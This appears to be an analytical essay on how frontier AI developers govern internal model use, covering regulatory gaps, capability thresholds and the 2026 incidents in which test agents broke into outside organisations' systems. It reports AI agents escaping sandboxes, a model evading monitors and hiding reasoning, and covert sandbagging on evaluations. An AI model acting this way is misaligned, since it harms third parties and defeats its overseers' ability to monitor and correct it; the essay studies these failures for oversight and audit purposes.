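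Frontier developers use their models this way on a far larger scale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Inside a company, a model may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The internal version can therefore carry different risks from the public one even if both run on the same underlying model.

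Internal use also affects later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flawed or compromised model could plant weaknesses in code, distort safety research or poison its successor's training data. Some models never come up for release. Anthropic doesn't plan to release its internal "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

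### Tests, staff use and autonomous work

"Internal use" covers at least three activities. In a research test, a company runs a model to learn about it, usually in a sealed computing environment called a sandbox. In routine staff use, employees give a model tasks and look at the results, as when an engineer asks for code and reads it before using it. In autonomous work with network access, an agent runs for hours or days without a person steering it and can reach other systems. A company can use one model in all three ways in the same week, but approving one use gives little reason to approve the others.

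OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some internal use. It requires review of significant agents even if they are only used internally, which covers the more important staff use and autonomous work. Whether it covers research tests depends on the model's rating. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical, whatever the release plans. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, welcomed the attention to misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) during internal use, but objected that the framework rarely states how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

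Anthropic's policy deals with internal use mainly through its Risk Reports. The August 2026 report describes software that reads the records of internal coding agents after they have worked, and stronger controls, such as sandboxes, for the most autonomous agents. These measures cover much staff use and autonomous work. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations," although it had monitored some high-risk tests. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safety controls. Firstpost reported that the February 2026 revision removed this requirement.

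Google DeepMind's reviews of large-scale internal use might cover a company-wide coding agent that speeds up AI research, but they would not cover a small test or a team of five that gives one agent the password to a production system.

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps.

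They call one gap "scope ambiguity", meaning that a company can't easily tell whether a rule covers internal use, or can argue that it doesn't. SB 53 and the New York act both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Under the federal proposal, officials could enforce the rules only after a company released a system externally.

Another problem is static compliance. The rules call for assessments at fixed points, but engineers can retrain an internal system or connect it to new tools at any time, because no customer depends on a stable version. By the time a quarterly summary reaches the state, the company may have stopped, changed and restarted the work it describes, as OpenAI did with some of its research in the summer of 2026.

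The remaining gap is that officials learn about an internal model mostly from its developer, whereas a public product generates complaints, press coverage and independent research. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, data and even the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

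The Californian and European rules compare as follows.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| When does internal use count? | The developer's framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively in-house | When a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, except systems built and used solely for scientific research |
| What must the developer report? | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | A report when a model goes on the market, including how the developer used it to build, oversee or evaluate models |
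| What if the system changes? | No rule on which changes need an update between reports | A new assessment after a material change in capabilities, with the developer judging what is material |
| What about incidents? | A report within 15 days | Reports of serious incidents throughout the model's life |
| What do officials see of an unreleased model? | The summaries, without the underlying test data | Mainly the developer's general safety framework |

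Neither set of rules requires an official to approve internal use before it starts. But SB 53 does protect certain employees who report dangers. This protection may matter more for internal models than for public products, because when only staff can see a model, they are the only people likely to notice a danger.

### What developers could disclose

SB 53 and the European code leave open what a report on internal use should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories.

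| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models |
| Usage | The kinds of task; whether agents run unsteered for minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
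| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors; results of misalignment tests |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

They acknowledge that some of these answers would help competitors or people trying to evade the safeguards. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality. Developers would revise their test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Their best evidence that outside access is worthwhile comes from a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

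The definition of an internal model also matters. Kwon and Casper define it as a system that only its developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if the public can also use it. The broader definition is better for auditors, because a public model may have more permissions and fewer safeguards when its developer uses it internally. But neither definition clearly covers a model that staff are only testing, and the worst known incidents of 2026 came from research tests.

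### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April.

Both developers had deliberately switched off safeguards that they use on public versions. OpenAI (2026) ran the test without its production classifiers, the programs that block high-risk hacking activity, and had made the models less likely to refuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says its models ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the test models did.

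No release review would have covered the OpenAI test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in June. That release depended on safeguards that the test removed, so approving the public product couldn't count as approving the test. The other was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In its statement, OpenAI did not say who had approved the test or on what conditions. It mentioned the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group only in describing its response to the break-in. It said that the committee was overseeing the investigation and that both bodies would receive the completed findings.

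OpenAI had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity that responders traced to agents in an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. They may have had good reasons, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave suspiciously. But that also makes ordinary security alerts hard to interpret during such a test, which is a reason to write down in advance what signs will end it.

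At Anthropic, nobody noticed the break-ins as they happened, so nobody had to judge an alert. They took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that runs evaluations, and Anthropic generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. On 23 July it began a full review of records from 141,006 test runs. It found signs of trouble that day and all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything. The evidence had been in the logs for up to three months, so better logs would have changed little unless someone was also responsible for reading them.

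Safeguards can also be missing without anyone choosing to remove them. From May 2025 until April 2026, 133 million of Anthropic's chats with contractors lacked its filters against help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August Risk Report that disclosed this also has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has since begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weakened protections.

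In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan said these incidents suggest that the evaluations developers publish before a release may not reflect where they have used the model. He also called the lack of safeguards "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name any.

### Why developers test without safeguards

A developer removes safeguards to measure what a model can do. If a filter blocks every hacking attempt, a low score shows that the filter works but not what the model could do without it. The developer needs to know this in case someone steals the model or gets past the filter, and to decide which capability threshold the model has reached. Independent testers also remove safeguards. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute disabled classifiers to measure the underlying capability of OpenAI's models.

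The case for such tests is strong, but Anthropic concedes that they are safe only if the company properly contains them. Removing the filters therefore needs its own approval, from someone who has seen evidence that the containment works and knows who will watch the run. Those two facts mattered most in July, and an approval that lists only the model and the benchmark would miss them.

Fifteen state attorneys general took a tougher position in a 3 August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published. They asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from evaluations that prompt its models to pursue advanced hacking, until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way". They also asked it to preserve its records, including any internal recommendations for more safeguards around testing, and demanded that it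 not punish employees who report unlawful or harmful activity.

A long halt to these tests would have made it harder for a developer to find out that a model had become dangerous. Four days after the letter, OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations from the preceding days, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. It didn't say whether those evaluations were the kind the attorneys general wanted stopped. Their condition was still reasonable, because a company that can't contain a test has no good argument against a demand to pause it.

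The letter and OpenAI's statement conflict on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. The attorneys general, relying on public reporting, wrote that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only after Hugging Face detected it and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally, but also that Hugging Face was already containing it when the two companies' teams made contact. Both companies may have noticed it separately, and the time of OpenAI's first internal report would show which noticed it first.

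The attorneys general said OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They did not cite SB 53. Only California's attorney general can enforce that law, and California's attorney general was not among the signatories.

### OpenAI's new internal gate

After the break-in, OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

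The larger change was to monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left out some other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new coverage:

- For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools.
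- For Astra, it must monitor every use with tools, including everyday work by staff.

Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

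Under the new rule, uncertainty is enough reason to stop an evaluation. In June, the on-call staff had let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The two half-hours could still give an agent about an hour to act. Carrying out the decision takes much less time. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The site also reported that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

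OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the model uses to produce its output (inference). This extra compute gives research teams an incentive to argue that their own work needs no monitoring. The ratio varies widely between jobs, but it also provides a rough check. If a team's monitoring compute is far below a fifth of its inference compute, someone should find out which runs it left unmonitored.

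OpenAI also created a gate before internal use. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the protections for Astra and similar models. "Blocking" means staff can't start using the model until it passes the evaluation. The overview doesn't specify the pass mark or who may waive it, so those are the first two things to ask for.

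Such an evaluation would catch some problems and miss others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. Anthropic likewise wrote after its incidents that its pre-release auditing had given no sign of misalignment this severe. Both cases are reasons to start internal use with a small group, as with customers, even after a model passes the evaluation.

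Monitoring has limits as well. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop is probably due partly to better behaviour, which other tests also suggested. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also get fewer flags for the same conduct, so the number of flags alone doesn't show how much safer Astra is.

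The repairs were not complete by the autumn. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reported. Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would add a gate before training, earlier than any use by staff. By November OpenAI had described its safeguards in three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and further protections for external release. It also brought in assessors from METR and three other organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

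Many of these rules first appeared in company announcements. OpenAI said in August that it would build them into its Preparedness Framework, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. A company can abandon a commitment made in a blog post more easily than one in a framework that SB 53 makes binding. An auditor can list each new control and note whether it appears in a binding framework, an internal policy or only an announcement.

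Anthropic made comparable changes. It paused its hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models. It then added to its internal evaluations a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by frontier agents, and asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously. In the past, Anthropic's human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. This could happen again, so a sample of dismissed alerts is worth reading in any audit.

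### The debate over keeping the strongest models internal

By November 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies' best models should ever reach the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all.

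Keeping a model internal reduces some risks. Criminals can't simply open an account, far fewer people can try to defeat the safeguards, and the developer can watch every session. The public might still benefit from the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of others.

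Restricting access protects much less against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was internal-only, and so was one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases address the concern about releasing too early, but they could also keep a powerful model in internal use for longer.

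An internal-only policy would also remove most of the outside scrutiny that a launch brings. Under the European code, for example, the detailed report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model used only internally might never need one. If a model can do valuable research without being released, its developer also has less reason to seek a release review. Withholding a model is a sound precaution only if the company reviews internal use at least as strictly as it would have reviewed a launch.

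### Taking an inventory

To check internal use, an auditor needs a list of every model used inside the company, with the date of first use, permissions and approval. Each use needs its own line, because one build may have several uses. The bank-software company's list might look like this.

| Build and use | First internal use | Permissions | Safeguards removed | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5, research test | 3 February | Runs code in a sandbox | Limit on transfers | Head of safety, 1 February |
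| Version 5, coding assistant for engineers | 20 February | Reads and changes payment code | None | None |
| Version 5, agent that runs tests overnight | 9 March | Logs in to the live payment system; reaches the internet | Human confirmation of transfers | Engineering team leader, 12 March |
| Version 4.8, assistant for support staff | 2 March | Reads customers' messages | None | Safety panel, for the public release in January |

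Only the research test was approved in advance by the right person for the right use. The engineers probably assumed that the test's approval also covered their coding assistant. The overnight agent has the most dangerous permissions, and it was approved three days late by someone whose team wanted the results. Version 4.8 passed a public release review, but the panel had no reason to consider whether the model should read every customer's messages.

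Unreviewed uses leave no file with the safety team, so computing bills are a better starting point, since every model runs on processors that somebody pays for. The company can match the bills against its store of model files, the passwords and keys it has issued to software agents, and the schedules of its training and test runs. The list of uses should also cover contractors and outside evaluators, whose use may appear only in contracts or in the logs of the service through which they reach the model. Large developers may already have software that can help. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

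The auditor can then pick a few running agents without warning and ask who approved each one's use, who would receive an alert about it tonight, and whether that person may stop it without asking the research team. The auditor should also ask the staff on duty to stop one agent whose work can safely be interrupted, and time how long they take. If an agent appears in the computing bills but not on the list, the company should suspend its credentials until someone with the authority to approve its use does so.

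## Checking thresholds: how a limit is read and when the reading changed

Even if every model on the auditor's list has an approval, some approvals may depend on a debatable judgement that the model is below a capability threshold. Boeing's use of a single sensor for MCAS likewise depended on a rating below "catastrophic". If the people who want to launch also interpret the threshold, they can get a lower rating without making the product any safer.

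Suppose the invented bank-software company has this rule: "If a version can carry out at least half of known payment frauds, a person must confirm every transfer it makes." Customers would dislike the extra step, so the product team hopes that version 5 stays below the limit. The team could help keep it below the limit in four ways.

| Move | What the team might do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
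| Choose a proxy test | Measure fraud skills with 20 tasks from an old collection | Who picked the tasks and the pass mark, and whether they had already seen any scores |
| Read an unclear clause | Decide that "known" frauds are only those the company's own clients have suffered | The earliest dated record of that reading |
| Decide what doubt implies | Treat a score just under half as proof that the version is below the limit | Whether the company had a rule for unclear results before the test, and whether it applies the same rule elsewhere |
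| Amend the policy | Raise the limit from half to three-quarters | The date of the new text, compared with the latest results and the next launch |

The auditor should compare the date of each interpretation with the date of the test result. If the interpretation came first, nobody could have fitted it to the result. If it came afterwards, the auditor should ask who made it and whether it made the launch easier. A late interpretation can be honest, because tests often expose unnoticed gaps in a rule. But if it removes an obstacle to a launch, someone without a stake in the launch should have made it.

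### How much doubt a test leaves

Version 5 solves 9 of the 20 fraud tasks, or 45 per cent, and the product team reports that it is below the limit. But the 20 tasks are only a sample of the frauds someone might attempt, and another 20 could have produced a different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. A common version, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of tasks n and a constant z of 1.96:

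(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 9 successes in 20 tasks, this comes to (0.546 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192, or about 26 to 66 per cent. This result fits "version 5 is below the limit" and "we cannot rule out that version 5 is above the limit" equally well. Whether a person must confirm the transfers therefore depends on the company's rule for doubt.

With only 20 tasks, that rule will decide most cases. A score of 5 or less would put the whole interval below half, and a score of 15 or more would put it above, but with any score from 6 to 14 the interval would include half. The company would need about 385 tasks to show that the true score of a version scoring 45 per cent is below half.

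Suppose the company clears every version that scores below half on a test of fraud tasks. A version whose true success rate is 60 per cent will pass about one time in eight. If the team tests it three times on fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, its chance of passing rises to about one in three. An auditor should therefore ask for every test run, including those left out of the report.

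Faulty tasks can also lower a score. If four of the 20 tasks are impossible, nine successes are 56 per cent of the remaining 16, which is over the limit. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a set of 20 difficult problems from its own research to help rule out a High rating for AI self-improvement. It later replaced the set, partly because some problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The flaw may not have affected the rating, since OpenAI had also used another test.

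OpenAI handles some doubts about test scores cautiously. Models often refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, which lowers their scores. On one 60-question test with a limit of 80 per cent, Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI relied on the higher figure, which put Astra over the limit.

OpenAI's rating of Astra's self-improvement ability seems less cautious. Astra scored 78 per cent (32 out of 41) on a test using real bugs from OpenAI's research, which the company reported as below its indicative threshold for High. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that score is about 63 to 88 per cent, so unless the threshold was above 88, this test alone couldn't rule out High. OpenAI ran four other tests and made an overall judgement, so the rating may still be right. An auditor should ask why OpenAI doesn't seem to count sampling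 error against a model here when it counts a refusal against a model in another category.

All these calculations assume that the model tries its best. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, can score below a threshold it is able to pass. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged in its real evaluations, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than the interval suggests.

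### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two thresholds. It was also the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, including one in which it broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks, up from 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered those passes necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it had no definitive proof that the model was that capable. It chose the High designation and added protections against misuse because it could not rule that capability out.

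OpenAI's framework lists each threshold in a table, with the risk next to the required safeguards. At the High cybersecurity threshold, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had apparently launched the model without these safeguards. The group also said that SB 53, the California law, made the framework binding.

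OpenAI answered that it had complied with the law. It said a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it has High cybersecurity skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

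The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column for risks, where OpenAI describes how a model with both abilities could get past its sandboxes and monitoring. The column for safeguards contains no such condition.

OpenAI's reading makes sense if the safeguards exist only to address that risk. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy gives this reading some support, because it links that ability to a safeguards report on misalignment. But OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can use to show protection against a misaligned model. Limited autonomy would then be one way to meet the requirement, in a written case that the Safety Advisory Group could reject, rather than a reason to skip it. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better. The practical difference is smaller than the dispute suggests, because OpenAI said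 the advisory group had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

The requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment, so the date when that began may matter more than the public launch date. If most of OpenAI's engineers were already using the model in January, the company needed to settle the question by then. An auditor could find that date in the same access logs that show unreviewed internal use.

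OpenAI's reading also depends on the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that it had no definitive way to assess this and used proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The published test results are mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" on the simulated networks, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. The evaluation group Apollo Research found the model much better at sabotage than earlier models, although it tested only short tasks in a simple setting. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI used that kind of argument to justify leaving out the safeguards.

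OpenAI handled uncertainty in two different ways in the same launch. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity skills because it could not rule them out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not definitively rule out either. If it had assumed that the model had both, the misalignment safeguards would have been required even on OpenAI's own reading of the clause. The company may have had much better evidence about autonomy than about hacking. If so, it should be able to show an auditor the proxy results and the pass marks it had set for them.

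OpenAI made the clarification in the system card on launch day, and it removed a requirement for that launch. On the public evidence, the timing, the effect and the fact that OpenAI made the decision itself all count against the clarification. An internal note giving the same reading before the company had any results for the model would change that assessment considerably. OpenAI has at least stayed close to its reading. In September, it still cited both Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously when explaining why internal use of the model needed safeguards. A reading that a company intends to keep belongs in the framework, and OpenAI could have put it there before the February launch.

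The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the complaint, and no enforcement action over the launch appears to have become public since. This doesn't mean that the state accepted OpenAI's reading. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements about compliance, so ambiguous wording would help OpenAI less against a charge that it had failed to follow its framework than against a charge that it had misstated its compliance.

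### OpenAI's rule for the highest level

OpenAI's rule for Critical models has changed since the first framework.

| Date | What OpenAI would do about a Critical model |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Stop developing it if the risk was still Critical with safeguards in place, and release it only if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or lower |
| April 2025 | Halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard, and release it only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
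| August and September 2026 | Pause work that did not meet new security requirements, then release the model once the company judged its safeguards sufficient |

Under the 2023 rule, too, good enough safeguards could lift the ban by lowering a model's score, but OpenAI had to bring the risk down to a named level on a scale it had already published. In 2025 it dropped the terms "low" and "medium", saying they had played no part in how it carried out the work. It could then meet the condition for restarting development by writing its own standard, which the framework didn't require anyone outside the company to approve.

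OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision introduced "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that this wording was almost meaningless because it would suit any level of danger. Both descriptions have some basis, since OpenAI added useful detail on what a safeguards report must contain but didn't say how much remaining risk would be too much.

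The 2025 revision also removed the persuasion category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said these harms did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through usage policies and investigations of misuse. OpenAI published its reason for this amendment, but the change also means that a model can no longer fail the framework's test for persuasion. An auditor should therefore check how close OpenAI's models were to the old persuasion limit in April 2025, when it also released o3.

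### Astra's rating and release

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule to Astra, in the summer of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Pauses some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls |
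| 18 August | Announces that it will revise the framework, with its largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of the threshold almost word for word, and did not interpret it in its own favour. Under that definition, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In one test, company experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed 12 more hours to do the same to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

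OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating, though it could have argued for a lower one on the grounds that two targets are not "many". It could also have cited Irregular, which saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and reported that Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had also published its doubts the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical, instead of waiting for more tests.

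There is a good case that the gate worked. Before the release, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically over cybersecurity.

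On a less favourable reading, OpenAI had turned a rule to stop into a condition that it could declare met. By 10 August, three weeks before the final rating, Axios had reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model. The 2025 rule was to "halt further development", but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a plan to slow development until the safeguards were ready. Some smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its finding that the safeguards were sufficient in the same statement, two days before the launch, which left outsiders little time to examine either.

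Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends partly on whether it had to halt development of a model that it could not rule out as Critical. In February, the company treated a model as High because it could not rule out that rating. The same approach would have required it to halt Astra's development on 7 August until it had specified a Critical standard. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it doesn't specify whether doubt alone triggers the halt. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it gave Astra the formal rating.

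OpenAI may have specified that standard before 28 August, since it attributed the restart to new safety and security requirements. It had described several of these ten days earlier, such as stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. An auditor should look for a dated document that sets out the full Critical standard, with pass marks, and compare its date with those of the safeguard tests. If the pass marks came first, Astra had to meet a real condition, but if OpenAI tested the safeguards it had and then called the results sufficient, the condition could hardly have stopped the launch.

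The threshold explains the restrictions on Astra from 7 August and at least part of the release delay more clearly than it explains the two-week training pause. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the company might have paused even if the framework had no Critical level.

Outside testers checked parts of the safeguards. Four private firms tried to break Astra's protections against misuse and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. OpenAI warned that its monitoring system might miss misaligned behaviour or react only after some harm had occurred. The Safety Advisory Group recommended accepting the safeguards as sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership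 did so.

The threshold affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but the public evidence doesn't show that it could have prevented the release entirely. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the advisory group what result in late August would have led it to recommend against the launch, and whether it had written that down.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic has changed its limits mainly by amending its policy. On 22 May 2025, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Among other things, these had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight days earlier, on 14 May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and narrowed the list of thieves that the security measures had to stop. It excluded insiders with lasting access to the systems that process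 the weights and insiders working under a foreign state's control.

Some of this counts in Anthropic's favour. It put the change into a new version of the policy, so readers did not have to guess how it was now interpreting the old one. It also applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. Stopping a determined employee who already has access is extremely difficult, so it may be more honest to admit that gap in a standard than to promise to close it.

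Anthropic narrowed the security requirement eight days before the first launch that depended on it. This made it easier to take the cautious view of the model's abilities, because the security standard that followed from that view was now easier to meet. An auditor should ask for the last internal security assessment under the old wording. If Anthropic had already met the old standard, the amendment made no difference to the launch. If it fell short only on protection against insiders, the company changed the limit to match what it could do.

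The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the requirement to pause training, was a much larger change. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally doesn't depend on any particular model's test results, so it's less likely that the company invented it to get one product released. The argument will also apply as long as Anthropic has competitors, so the old promise is unlikely to return unless governments or rivals accept similar limits.

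The timing still needs checking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than ten weeks after it rewrote its policy. The company may have had early test results for Mythos while it was drafting the new policy. If so, the people who approved the rewrite should have seen those results and recorded what the old policy would have required.

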